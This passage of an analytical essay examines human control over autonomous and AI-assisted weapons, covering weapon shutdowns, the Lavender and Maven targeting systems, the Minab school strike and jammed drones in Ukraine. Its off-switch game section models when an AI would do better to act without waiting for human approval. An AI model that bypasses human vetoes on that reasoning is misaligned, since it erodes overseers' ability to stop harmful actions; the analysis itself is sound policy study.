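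The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) repeated a report that an officer had risked her life but was unable to stop the gun. The article also said the burst lasted one-eighth of a second, which would have left her no time to try once the firing started. IOL reported that she went forward to help clear the jam, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to stop the gun while it was firing.

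The cause was also disputed. In the first days, the armed forces investigated a possible software fault, ITWeb reported, although their spokesman said they assumed the problem was mechanical. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical error and ruled out software and human negligence, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008). The board traced the failure to a lever connected with the mechanism that swings the gun from side to side. The trade publication Army Technology called the problem a design flaw and reported that an inspection had found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns.

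The broken pins support the mechanical explanation, but outsiders could not check the board's reasoning because the armed forces did not release the board's report. Sowetan (2007) reported that a soldiers' union wanted independent ballistics experts to certify the guns as safe. The opposition party Freedom Front Plus demanded the report's publication in January 2008 and again under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, Sisulu told parliament that the matter was so sensitive that the chief of the armed forces would brief her on the findings in person if she asked.

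The accident shows that a powerful gun can kill many people before anyone can respond. It is poor evidence about autonomous targeting. Although people sometimes describe it as a robot turning on its operators, the official findings give no reason to think that a computer chose the soldiers as targets.

Afterwards, the army stopped firing all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly. If ten guns did have broken pins, the suspension may well have prevented another accident. A stop can therefore protect people from later accidents even when it comes too late to prevent the first.

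### What deactivation leaves behind

Even a shutdown that works perfectly may leave a dangerous situation. At Three Mile Island, an automatic system stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core kept producing heat and still needed cooling. In 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan also shut down correctly after an earthquake. A tsunami then flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling pumps, and the reactors melted down.

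Shutting down a missile launcher does not recall missiles already in the air. It may even make them harder to abort, if they depend on the launcher's radar or data link to receive commands.

An operator who shuts down one weapon may leave others running with the same fault. If a software error makes one air-defence battery misidentify an aircraft, identical batteries may have the same error. Somebody has to warn the other crews and persuade them to stop, although their screens may show nothing wrong.

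Turning off a defensive weapon also removes the protection it provides. Suppose a ship's crew sees its air-defence system attack a friendly helicopter during a missile attack. Turning the system off would protect other friendly aircraft but could let the next missile hit the ship. The crew might do better to block fire in one direction or return to approving each shot, if the system allows it and there is time. People may hesitate to intervene when their only option is a complete shutdown.

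Restarting a system is also risky because it may come back in the mode that caused the trouble. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, returning a launcher from standby let it fire automatically. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they reverted to an earlier version of the software without realizing what it would activate. Before restarting a weapon, a crew needs to know its mode, whether it still has targets waiting, and whether anyone has fixed the original fault.

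Sometimes nobody can be sure that a weapon is off. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer responds to commands. It could disrupt its own side's operations even without firing, because soldiers would have to stay away from it.

### Does a switch make people delegate more and watch less?

Some critics of autonomous weapons worry that an off switch makes people rely too much on the machine. Commanders might hand it more decisions because they believe someone can always stop it, and supervisors might pay less attention because they expect to be able to fix any mistake. The argument is reasonable, but its two claims about human behaviour need testing separately.

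The evidence so far is indirect. Skitka's flight experiment linked errors with students' feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility, but Skitka did not vary whether they had an off switch. The Patriot case is closer to the critics' worry. The developers assumed, without testing it, that operators would make up for the computer's known errors, and the presence of a person seems to have made those errors more acceptable. But this is only one weapon programme, and it doesn't show what the developers would have done if no operator could intervene.

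*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses the screens and controls that let operators monitor a weapon and deactivate or override it. Puscas considers these critical to human control, but writes that control does not depend on them alone. It can also include limits on the weapon's targets and on where it operates, with the operator able to intervene if those limits fail or conditions change. She warns that people may trust autonomous systems too much or too little, but this warning concerns the technology as a whole and does not establish that an off switch causes either problem.

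A switch could also make people more attentive, because they have more reason to look for mistakes if they can stop the machine and save lives. A fair test would give only some supervisors a switch, then compare how much work the two groups handed to the machine and how often they checked it.

A switch may reduce wrongful attacks even if it leads to more delegation. Suppose that without a switch, a commander would use automatic fire on 30 nights a year, with an average of one wrongful attack every 10 nights, or three a year. A switch that stops 40% of wrongful attacks would reduce this to 1.8. If the commander then felt safe enough to use automatic fire on 50 nights, the total would return to three. Beyond 50 nights, there would be more wrongful attacks than without the switch. This assumes that the extra nights are as risky as the original ones and that supervisors watch as closely as before.

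### The off-switch game

The value of a veto also depends on how well the person uses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to examine when a robot that is trying to serve a person would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

In the model, the robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the person would benefit from it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Switching off is worth zero. The gain from waiting is the expected value of letting the person decide, minus the higher of zero and the expected value of acting at once.

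If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

The advantage of waiting for a person's decision shrinks as that person becomes less reliable. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9, because that person allows every good action and stops every bad one. If the person is wrong about 20% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, waiting is worth 6.2. If both error rates are 40%, waiting is worth only 3.4, so the robot would do better to act without asking.

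Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, because the assumptions behind the original calculations are usually unrealistic.

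The off-switch game makes human supervision easier than it would be in most combat. The robot waits for an answer, as a weapon does with a human in the loop, and the person can take as long as they need. A weapon with a human on the loop acts unless the supervisor stops it, so even a supervisor with excellent judgment can decide too late to prevent the attack.

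## Is a person who approves each machine-generated target in control?

A person who doubts a target recommended by a decision-support system can decline to approve it without needing an off switch. But refusal prevents a wrongful strike only if the approver has enough information and time to discover that the target is wrong, and if their orders leave them free to refuse.

Much of the public evidence on this question comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran in 2026. Most of it was given to journalists by anonymous sources.

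### How a person or a building gets onto the list

Israeli intelligence has long kept a "target bank", a list of the precise locations of tunnels, weapons and militants. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

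The army built AI systems to fill the target bank faster. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lets analysts search a vast store of intercepted messages, satellite footage and social media posts, and suggests the coordinates of targets such as tunnels and rockets. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer told the Post that these tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

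Lavender identifies people by scoring how likely each one is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. People who flee bombing also change address, and a militant's neighbours may be in the same group chat.

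An analyst could open a record and see the information behind a prediction, but the reports that senior commanders received didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. An internal audit found that some of the programs for processing Arabic misunderstood key slang, and a commander who didn't know that software had produced a finding had no reason to ask whether it had misunderstood slang.

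A confidence score can also look more informative than it is. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an allied team has spent 16 hours preparing. The recommendation has a score of 0.94. If such scores are accurate, about six in every 100 targets with this score are wrong, but the officer can't tell whether this is one of them. An officer needs other evidence to check the score against, and the article proposes that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

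### Twenty seconds or five hours?

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender's existence in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. He reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, and didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

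That check can catch an error only when Lavender has marked a woman, and it provides no evidence that a marked man is a militant.

The army rejected this account. In statements quoted by The Cove, it described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The army also said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

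*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compared the two sides' accounts and found them at least partly consistent. Both describe software that gathers the data and a person who approves the result. The article raises the question of what happens between those steps, in particular whether anyone analyses and vets a target before it goes to the team that handles the strike. An officer can approve every target after spending only 20 seconds on each.

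The Washington Post later reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, which took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

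Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, write that reports that targets were approved in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, that is, Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post's article supports their emphasis on rules, since it describes the army lowering its standard of corroboration. It is much weaker evidence against the 20-second figure. Vetting that takes at least three minutes contradicts that figure only if both describe the same step, and the 20 seconds could be the final approval after an analyst has finished. The Post's sources also describe cases with no corroboration, which could have taken less than 20 seconds. There seem to be no public figures on how many targets received each kind of check, so outsiders can't work out a typical time.

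Commanders also set a limit on how many civilian deaths they would accept. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put it at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. The army says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. Under a limit of 15, an officer could spend longer checking a target, identify the militant correctly, follow every rule and still approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

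An Israeli soldier gave the Post another example, from a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the buildings' occupancy by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the estimated occupancy was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

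Suppose 80 people normally live in one of these buildings. If the phone count puts occupancy at 25%, it implies that 20 people are still inside, and the light is green. If the count misses half of the people present, because they are children or their batteries have run out, 40 people are inside and the light is still green. The soldier said that phoning residents to check whether they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

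### What the Maven Smart System saves

The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, also combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it also suggests weapons and uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. An approver may therefore receive a target, its ranking and the legal case for attacking it from the same system. If all three depend on one wrong database entry, their agreement is not evidence that the entry is right.

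The main claim for Maven is that it saves time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to target 100 times faster with 20 people. The corps performed about as well as an American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The staff numbers also differ by a factor of about 100, so the two savings may come from the same comparison, and if so they shouldn't be multiplied.

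Kahn and colleagues don't report what share of wrong targets each group caught. If most of the 2,000 people were moving information, the military could replace them without losing much scrutiny. But someone who handles a file on its way to the commander can also notice that something looks odd.

Military Times reports that, according to Defense Department data, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. Retrieving a known site from a database is a different task, and Maven can do it flawlessly and still recommend the wrong building if the database is out of date.

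### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By about 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

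Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told Bloomberg that the site then went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. They said some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

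Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets and has already caught some anomalies.

If the officials are right, the mistake resembles an error of omission, because people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was valid. According to Palantir, the software was never meant to give that warning.

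Maven was only one step, because under American doctrine analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also take part in choosing targets. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and its leaders had decided not to involve such teams in planning. No one from these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error.

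Being able to redirect a Tomahawk in flight is of no use when the people in charge believe the target is correct.

### What the inquiries have established

No official American account explains how anyone verified the target in Minab. The Pentagon began its investigation in March 2026. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), summarizing an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

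In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without adequately verifying it. It considered this more than negligence.

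The mission found that verification was inadequate, but that finding doesn't establish who reviewed the target, what was on their screen or whether they deferred to Maven. Bloomberg's sources give a somewhat different account, emphasizing the site's outdated classification rather than a report that a commander was present. Both accounts could be true, but a reviewer would need different evidence to catch each mistake. A current photograph of the playground would cast doubt on the classification, but it couldn't show whether a commander was inside.

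Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans retained final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The same article notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final call, though this is not a finding.

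Even if they are right, the person who gave the order may have had no way to check it. A few months before the war, Kahn (2025) warned in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that relying on a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security".

### How long can a reviewer spend on each target?

The average time available for each review is:

reviewers on duty × 3,600 seconds ÷ (targets per hour × reviews per target)

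American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. The table assumes exactly 1,000 targets, approvals that kept pace with the strikes, two 12-hour shifts and no breaks. The two larger staff sizes come from the Maven comparison, but there is no evidence that either matches the number of people who reviewed the Iran targets.

| Total staff | On duty | Time per target with one review | Time per review if each target needs three |
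|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 8 hours |

The real reviewers may have had longer, because planners chose at least some of the targets before the war. If 10 people on duty had started 10 days earlier, they could have spent almost two and a half hours on each target. So a high rate of strikes doesn't prove that the reviews were rushed. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalize these targets.

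Suppose the 300 soldiers at the target centre for Gaza worked in three shifts and half of those on duty vetted targets, so that 50 reviewers were working at any time. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets between 7 October and mid-December 2023. That is about 13 an hour, which would have given the 50 reviewers more than three and a half hours for each target. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated that the army hit roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Even at that rate, the reviewers would have had about 25 minutes for each target.

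These are generous estimates, because reviewers also spend time on recommendations they reject. Still, they suggest that a shortage of analysts can't by itself explain 20-second approvals, though a shortage of senior officers might. If one officer had to sign every target at the peak rate, he or she would have had 30 seconds for each.

The length of Lavender's list can also limit the time available to check each name. If the same 50 people worked around the clock to check all 37,000 names, they would finish in about four hours at 20 seconds a name, 37 hours at three minutes, or 154 days at five hours. To have the whole list ready within a week, a commander would have to limit the average check to about 14 minutes.

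Gospel also increased the workload. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day, which is 730 times as many. If a team had spent a 40-hour week on each target before, it would now have just over three minutes for each, working the same hours.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has useful evidence to examine. A reviewer could have studied the database entry that called the school in Minab a military facility for an hour without discovering the error, whereas a recent satellite image might have raised doubts within a minute.

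### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose officers receive 1,000 recommended targets, of which 100 are wrong, and approve them all. They may have trusted the machine too much, but they could also have approved every target for other reasons.

The operators may have deferred to the machine. In that case, their orders required a real check and they had the time and information to do it, but they didn't look or discounted what they saw. This is automation bias, which experiments have found at widely varying rates.

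Another explanation is that officers were ordered to defer. If commanders have told officers to adopt a list without checking it, careful and careless officers will approve the same targets. The Cove cites the defence analyst Peter Layton on Lavender and describes the reported 20-second approvals as "a cognitive failure". If Abraham's account of the army's sweeping approval is right, this diagnosis is at best incomplete, because officers who didn't examine the intelligence were doing what the army allowed.

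Commanders may also have set a threshold that accepts many errors. Suppose software scores people from 0 to 100, and the rules allow an attack on anyone above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 90, the software marks 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Lowering the cut-off to 70 raises the total to 5,000 and the errors to 1,000. Officers who carefully confirm that every score exceeds 70 have followed the rules, but they have still approved attacks on 1,000 people who aren't militants. Requiring one piece of corroboration instead of two can have a similar effect.

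Training operators to be more sceptical might reduce the first kind of failure but would do little about failures caused by an order or a threshold. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish these kinds of failure.

| Evidence | Operators defer | An order tells them to defer | The threshold accepts many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and spoken orders | Require a real check | Waive the check or make it a formality | Require a check against a low standard |
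| Logs of time spent and files opened | Vary between operators under the same orders | Show less checking by nearly everyone from the date of the order | May show long and careful checks |
| Test targets that are wrong, with the proof in the file | Some operators miss them | Nearly all get through while the order stands | Get through if they meet the standard, even when operators see the proof |

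A high approval rate does not by itself show that officers are failing to check targets, since those who approve 99% of recommendations may be doing their job well if 99% are right. Investigators would have to find out how many of the approved targets were wrong, without relying on the label that led to the strike to decide whether a dead man was a militant. Interviews help, but operators have a reason to blame their orders, and commanders to blame the operators.

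The failures can also occur together, as they may have in Gaza. The Post's sources say that the standard of corroboration was lowered and that some soldiers skipped corroboration altogether. Those soldiers may have been deferring to Lavender, or a superior may have told them that checking was unnecessary. An investigator could tell which from the orders and from logs kept before and after the rule changed.

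In the Minab case, the most useful evidence would be a record of who opened the site's entry in Maven, which images they viewed, and what instructions they had for rechecking old classifications. If reviewers had a recent image and never opened it, that would suggest they deferred to the existing classification, unless their orders made the check optional. If the process gave them only the old database entry, even a diligent approver would have had little chance of saving the school.

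## Can one person supervise many weapons, or weapons out of contact?

An officer can check a list of proposed targets one at a time while the rest wait, but a person supervising several weapons in flight has to divide their attention because the weapons keep moving. An enemy who jams the radio link can also cut the supervisor off from the weapons completely.

### How many vehicles one operator can manage

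Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work well without attention (neglect time) and how long the person needs for each intervention (interaction time). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, set out an equation linking fan-out to the time a robot stays active and the time each interaction takes. A common version of the estimate is:

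fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 12 seconds. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator has time to deal with five others (60 ÷ 12 = 5), so one person can supervise six drones in total.

This operator is never free, because six 12-second interventions fill the whole 72-second cycle. The estimate also assumes that each drone needs help exactly when its turn comes. The table uses a standard queueing model to show what happens if the times vary randomly around the same averages and the operator helps the drones in the order they need it.

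| Drones per operator | Average wait before the operator responds | Requests that wait more than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 7% |
| 3 | 5 seconds | 16% |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 26% |
| 6 | 17 seconds | 50% |

Suppose a wait of more than 10 seconds is dangerous, and a commander will accept such a wait for at most a tenth of requests. The operator can then supervise only two drones rather than six.

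Queues reduce the number of machines one person can supervise for some purposes but not others. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, which simulated robots surveying an area, found that the largest team one person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out. This is compatible with the queueing example, where an operator with six drones is idle about a fifth of the time. Adding a seventh would get more work done, although every drone would wait longer. The longer wait may be worthwhile in a survey, but an operator has to respond without delay to a weapon heading for the wrong vehicle.

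Averages are also little help when several drones need attention at once. Suppose a software fault sends all six towards the wrong targets, with 30 seconds until impact. An operator who needs 12 seconds for each drone can stop only two. A single command to stop the whole group would save more people, but if only some of the drones had the wrong targets, it would also stop the correct attacks.

Air-defence crews can run out of time with only two engagements. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Patriot's automatic mode gives operators about 15 seconds to reject an engagement. An operator who needed 12 seconds to check each engagement would not have time to check two that began at the same moment.

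### What the experiments found

Cummings and Guerlain tested how many Tomahawk missiles one operator could supervise in a simulation. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slower version and every two minutes in the faster one, with 13 or 14 participants in each condition. Cummings and colleagues report that at both speeds, people performed significantly worse and knew less about what was happening with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

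Sixteen is a high estimate of how many weapons one person can supervise. The operators in these studies planned and gave high-level instructions but did not steer anything, and Cummings and colleagues caution that the results don't apply to every military task. Someone who has to study a picture and decide whether a vehicle is civilian may reach their limit with far fewer.

Software can raise the limit by shortening each intervention. If it recommended an answer and cut the operator's time from 12 seconds to 5, the fan-out estimate would rise from 6 to 13. But the operator may need those seven seconds to check the answer.

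Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that illustrates the risk. Participants used decision-support software to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units. Other versions ranked the pairings, gave the best three or gave only the best one.

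Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but wrong ones sharply reduced their accuracy, even when the software had only ranked the options. People who received information without a recommendation did not show this drop. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, which fits the earlier findings on reliable automation. An interface that lets one person supervise twice as many weapons may do so partly by discouraging the checks the supervisor is there to make.

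### When the link fails

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. If the noise blocks the link in both directions, the supervisor loses the drone's video, and the drone can't receive a veto or an abort command. The supervisor then can't use the link to notice a mistake or stop it. Satellite navigation uses separate signals, but an enemy can jam those too, and then the drone may be unable to determine its position.

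A drone with a human in the loop doesn't attack if it loses its link, because it needs the human's approval. One with a human on the loop attacks unless the human stops it, so jamming its link in effect takes the human out of the loop. Designers can avoid this by programming the drone to do something else when the link fails, though every option has a drawback.

| What the drone does after losing the link | Main advantage | Main risks |
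|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | Spares people near the target | The enemy can defeat an attack by jamming; the drone may get lost or come back armed |
| Loiters until the link returns | Gives the operator a chance to regain control | Enemy fire may destroy it; it still needs a rule for when its fuel runs low |
| Destroys itself | Prevents a later attack and capture by the enemy | The blast or debris may hurt people below; a brief fault can waste the drone |
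| Continues to a target that a person chose | Completes an attack that somebody approved | Nobody can abort if civilians arrive or the drone starts following the wrong object |
| Continues searching and chooses a target itself | Works despite jamming | Nobody can approve the target or stop the attack |

Manufacturers and armies rarely publish these settings. KrattWorks, a drone maker, told IEEE Spectrum (*How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*) that when its drone is jammed, it can return home or keep flying until it regains satellite navigation.

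The last row of the table resembles what Ukrainian officials say is happening over Kyiv. In early December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, said that jamming had forced Russian drones to choose targets with their onboard systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). According to the Ukrainian news site Vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report, he said that one program keeps a jammed drone searching for as long as it has fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere. He also said that jamming can't shoot these drones down or redirect them (Stanovych, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, 2026). Beskrestnov works for one side in the war, and outsiders can't easily check how a drone was programmed. If he is right, jamming can spoil a drone's aim without preventing it from hitting the city.

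### Drones that finish an attack alone

The best-established use of AI in Ukraine's drones is much narrower. An operator finds a target and flies the drone towards it, and software then stores the target's image and follows the target if it moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that Ukraine developed this technology because Russian jamming was cutting off drones before they reached their targets. The software typically takes over for the last several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026).

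The technology spread to small, short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Some of the evidence that it works comes from video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The drone locked on to a target and kept going after it lost its signal, Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

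Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a pilot from Ukraine's 58th Brigade credited it with a hit on what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a pilot from the 110th Brigade called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. These two accounts can't establish how often a drone loses its target or locks on to the wrong one.

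In these attacks a person has chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon, but the operator can't abort the attack once the link is lost. Many systems use AI only to navigate. Russia's newest Geran-4 drones stay on route by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. That feature by itself doesn't select targets.

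On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Russian operators had directed the drone there, but software was supposed to choose the exact target on arrival, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank. Kateryna Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

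Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. An unencrypted computer held images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed what the drone had been trained to attack.

Journalists saw similar computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, and the account of how it selected targets relies on Ukrainian experts and officials. The evidence that Russia sent drones without an operator link is therefore stronger than the evidence about exactly what the software did in this attack.

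If the account is correct, nobody could have aborted the attack after launch, even without jamming. But a working link would have protected the people at the gas station only if the operator who sent the drone there had wanted to spare them.

Beskrestnov said that by October 2026 Ukraine was detecting dozens of such Molniya drones near Zaporizhzhia every day (UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, said that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones are fully autonomous and others combine automatic and remote control. He also said that their target recognition produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement, according to OBOZ.UA.

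Ukraine has tested such weapons too. By the government's own account, given by then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, a fully autonomous system attacked fuel depots and military equipment in Crimea for several months without civilian casualties (La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*). Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a 2026 article on the Swiss news site Watson, reports that a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones had also killed Russian soldiers in a "test" about two years earlier.

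### Groups and swarms

Six drones flying together are a swarm only if they coordinate with one another, for example by dividing up targets so that two don't attack the same vehicle. If the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia were transmitting nothing, they could not have been coordinating by radio. Operators may simply have launched them at the same time.

Ukrainian start-ups have developed drones that can coordinate in swarms or carry out an attack after losing contact with the operator, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*. This does not show that they are regularly used in combat. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the industry had largely focused on guiding drones through the last part of an attack.

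The fan-out formula fits a true swarm poorly, because the operator can direct the whole group with one order. But this doesn't make the swarm's targets easier to check. Suppose 20 drones each choose a target and wait for approval, and the operator has one minute. To check every target, the operator would have three seconds for each. If each check took 12 seconds, the operator could check five and would have to reject the other 15 or approve them unchecked.

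### Can limits set before launch replace a live supervisor?

UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that jamming is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons. If a drone needs approval at the last moment, an enemy can make it useless by blocking the message. A drone that doesn't need approval avoids this problem but may have nobody watching it, so supervision is weakest where militaries most want autonomy.

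A link that is harder to jam can sometimes make the choice unnecessary. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam but which limits the drone's range. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that Russia has put mesh networks into its long-range drones, which lets them relay signals for one another. These links preserve the operator's control, but they help civilians only when the operator is trying to avoid harming them. Russia uses its mesh networks to strike Kyiv more precisely.

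Supporters of autonomous weapons can also reply that people exercise control before launch. A commander could order a drone to search only one stretch of road, for ten minutes, for tanks. One expert interviewed by UNN described a version of this in which the operator guides the drone to the target area, where it searches after losing contact. The expert also warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and endanger civilians or its own side's troops.

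Distance also makes the commander's information older by the time the weapon arrives. At 180 kilometres an hour, a 200-kilometre flight takes 67 minutes, long enough for a military convoy to leave and a bus to stop in the same place.

Without a link, a time limit is easier to enforce than a limit on place or target type. It needs only a clock and a safe way to end the flight. A limit on place works only if the drone can determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite signals. Some drones can do this by matching the ground below with stored images, and Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that Ukrainian special forces use this method as a backup. A limit on target type depends on the recognition software, so it fails whenever the software identifies a bus as a tank.

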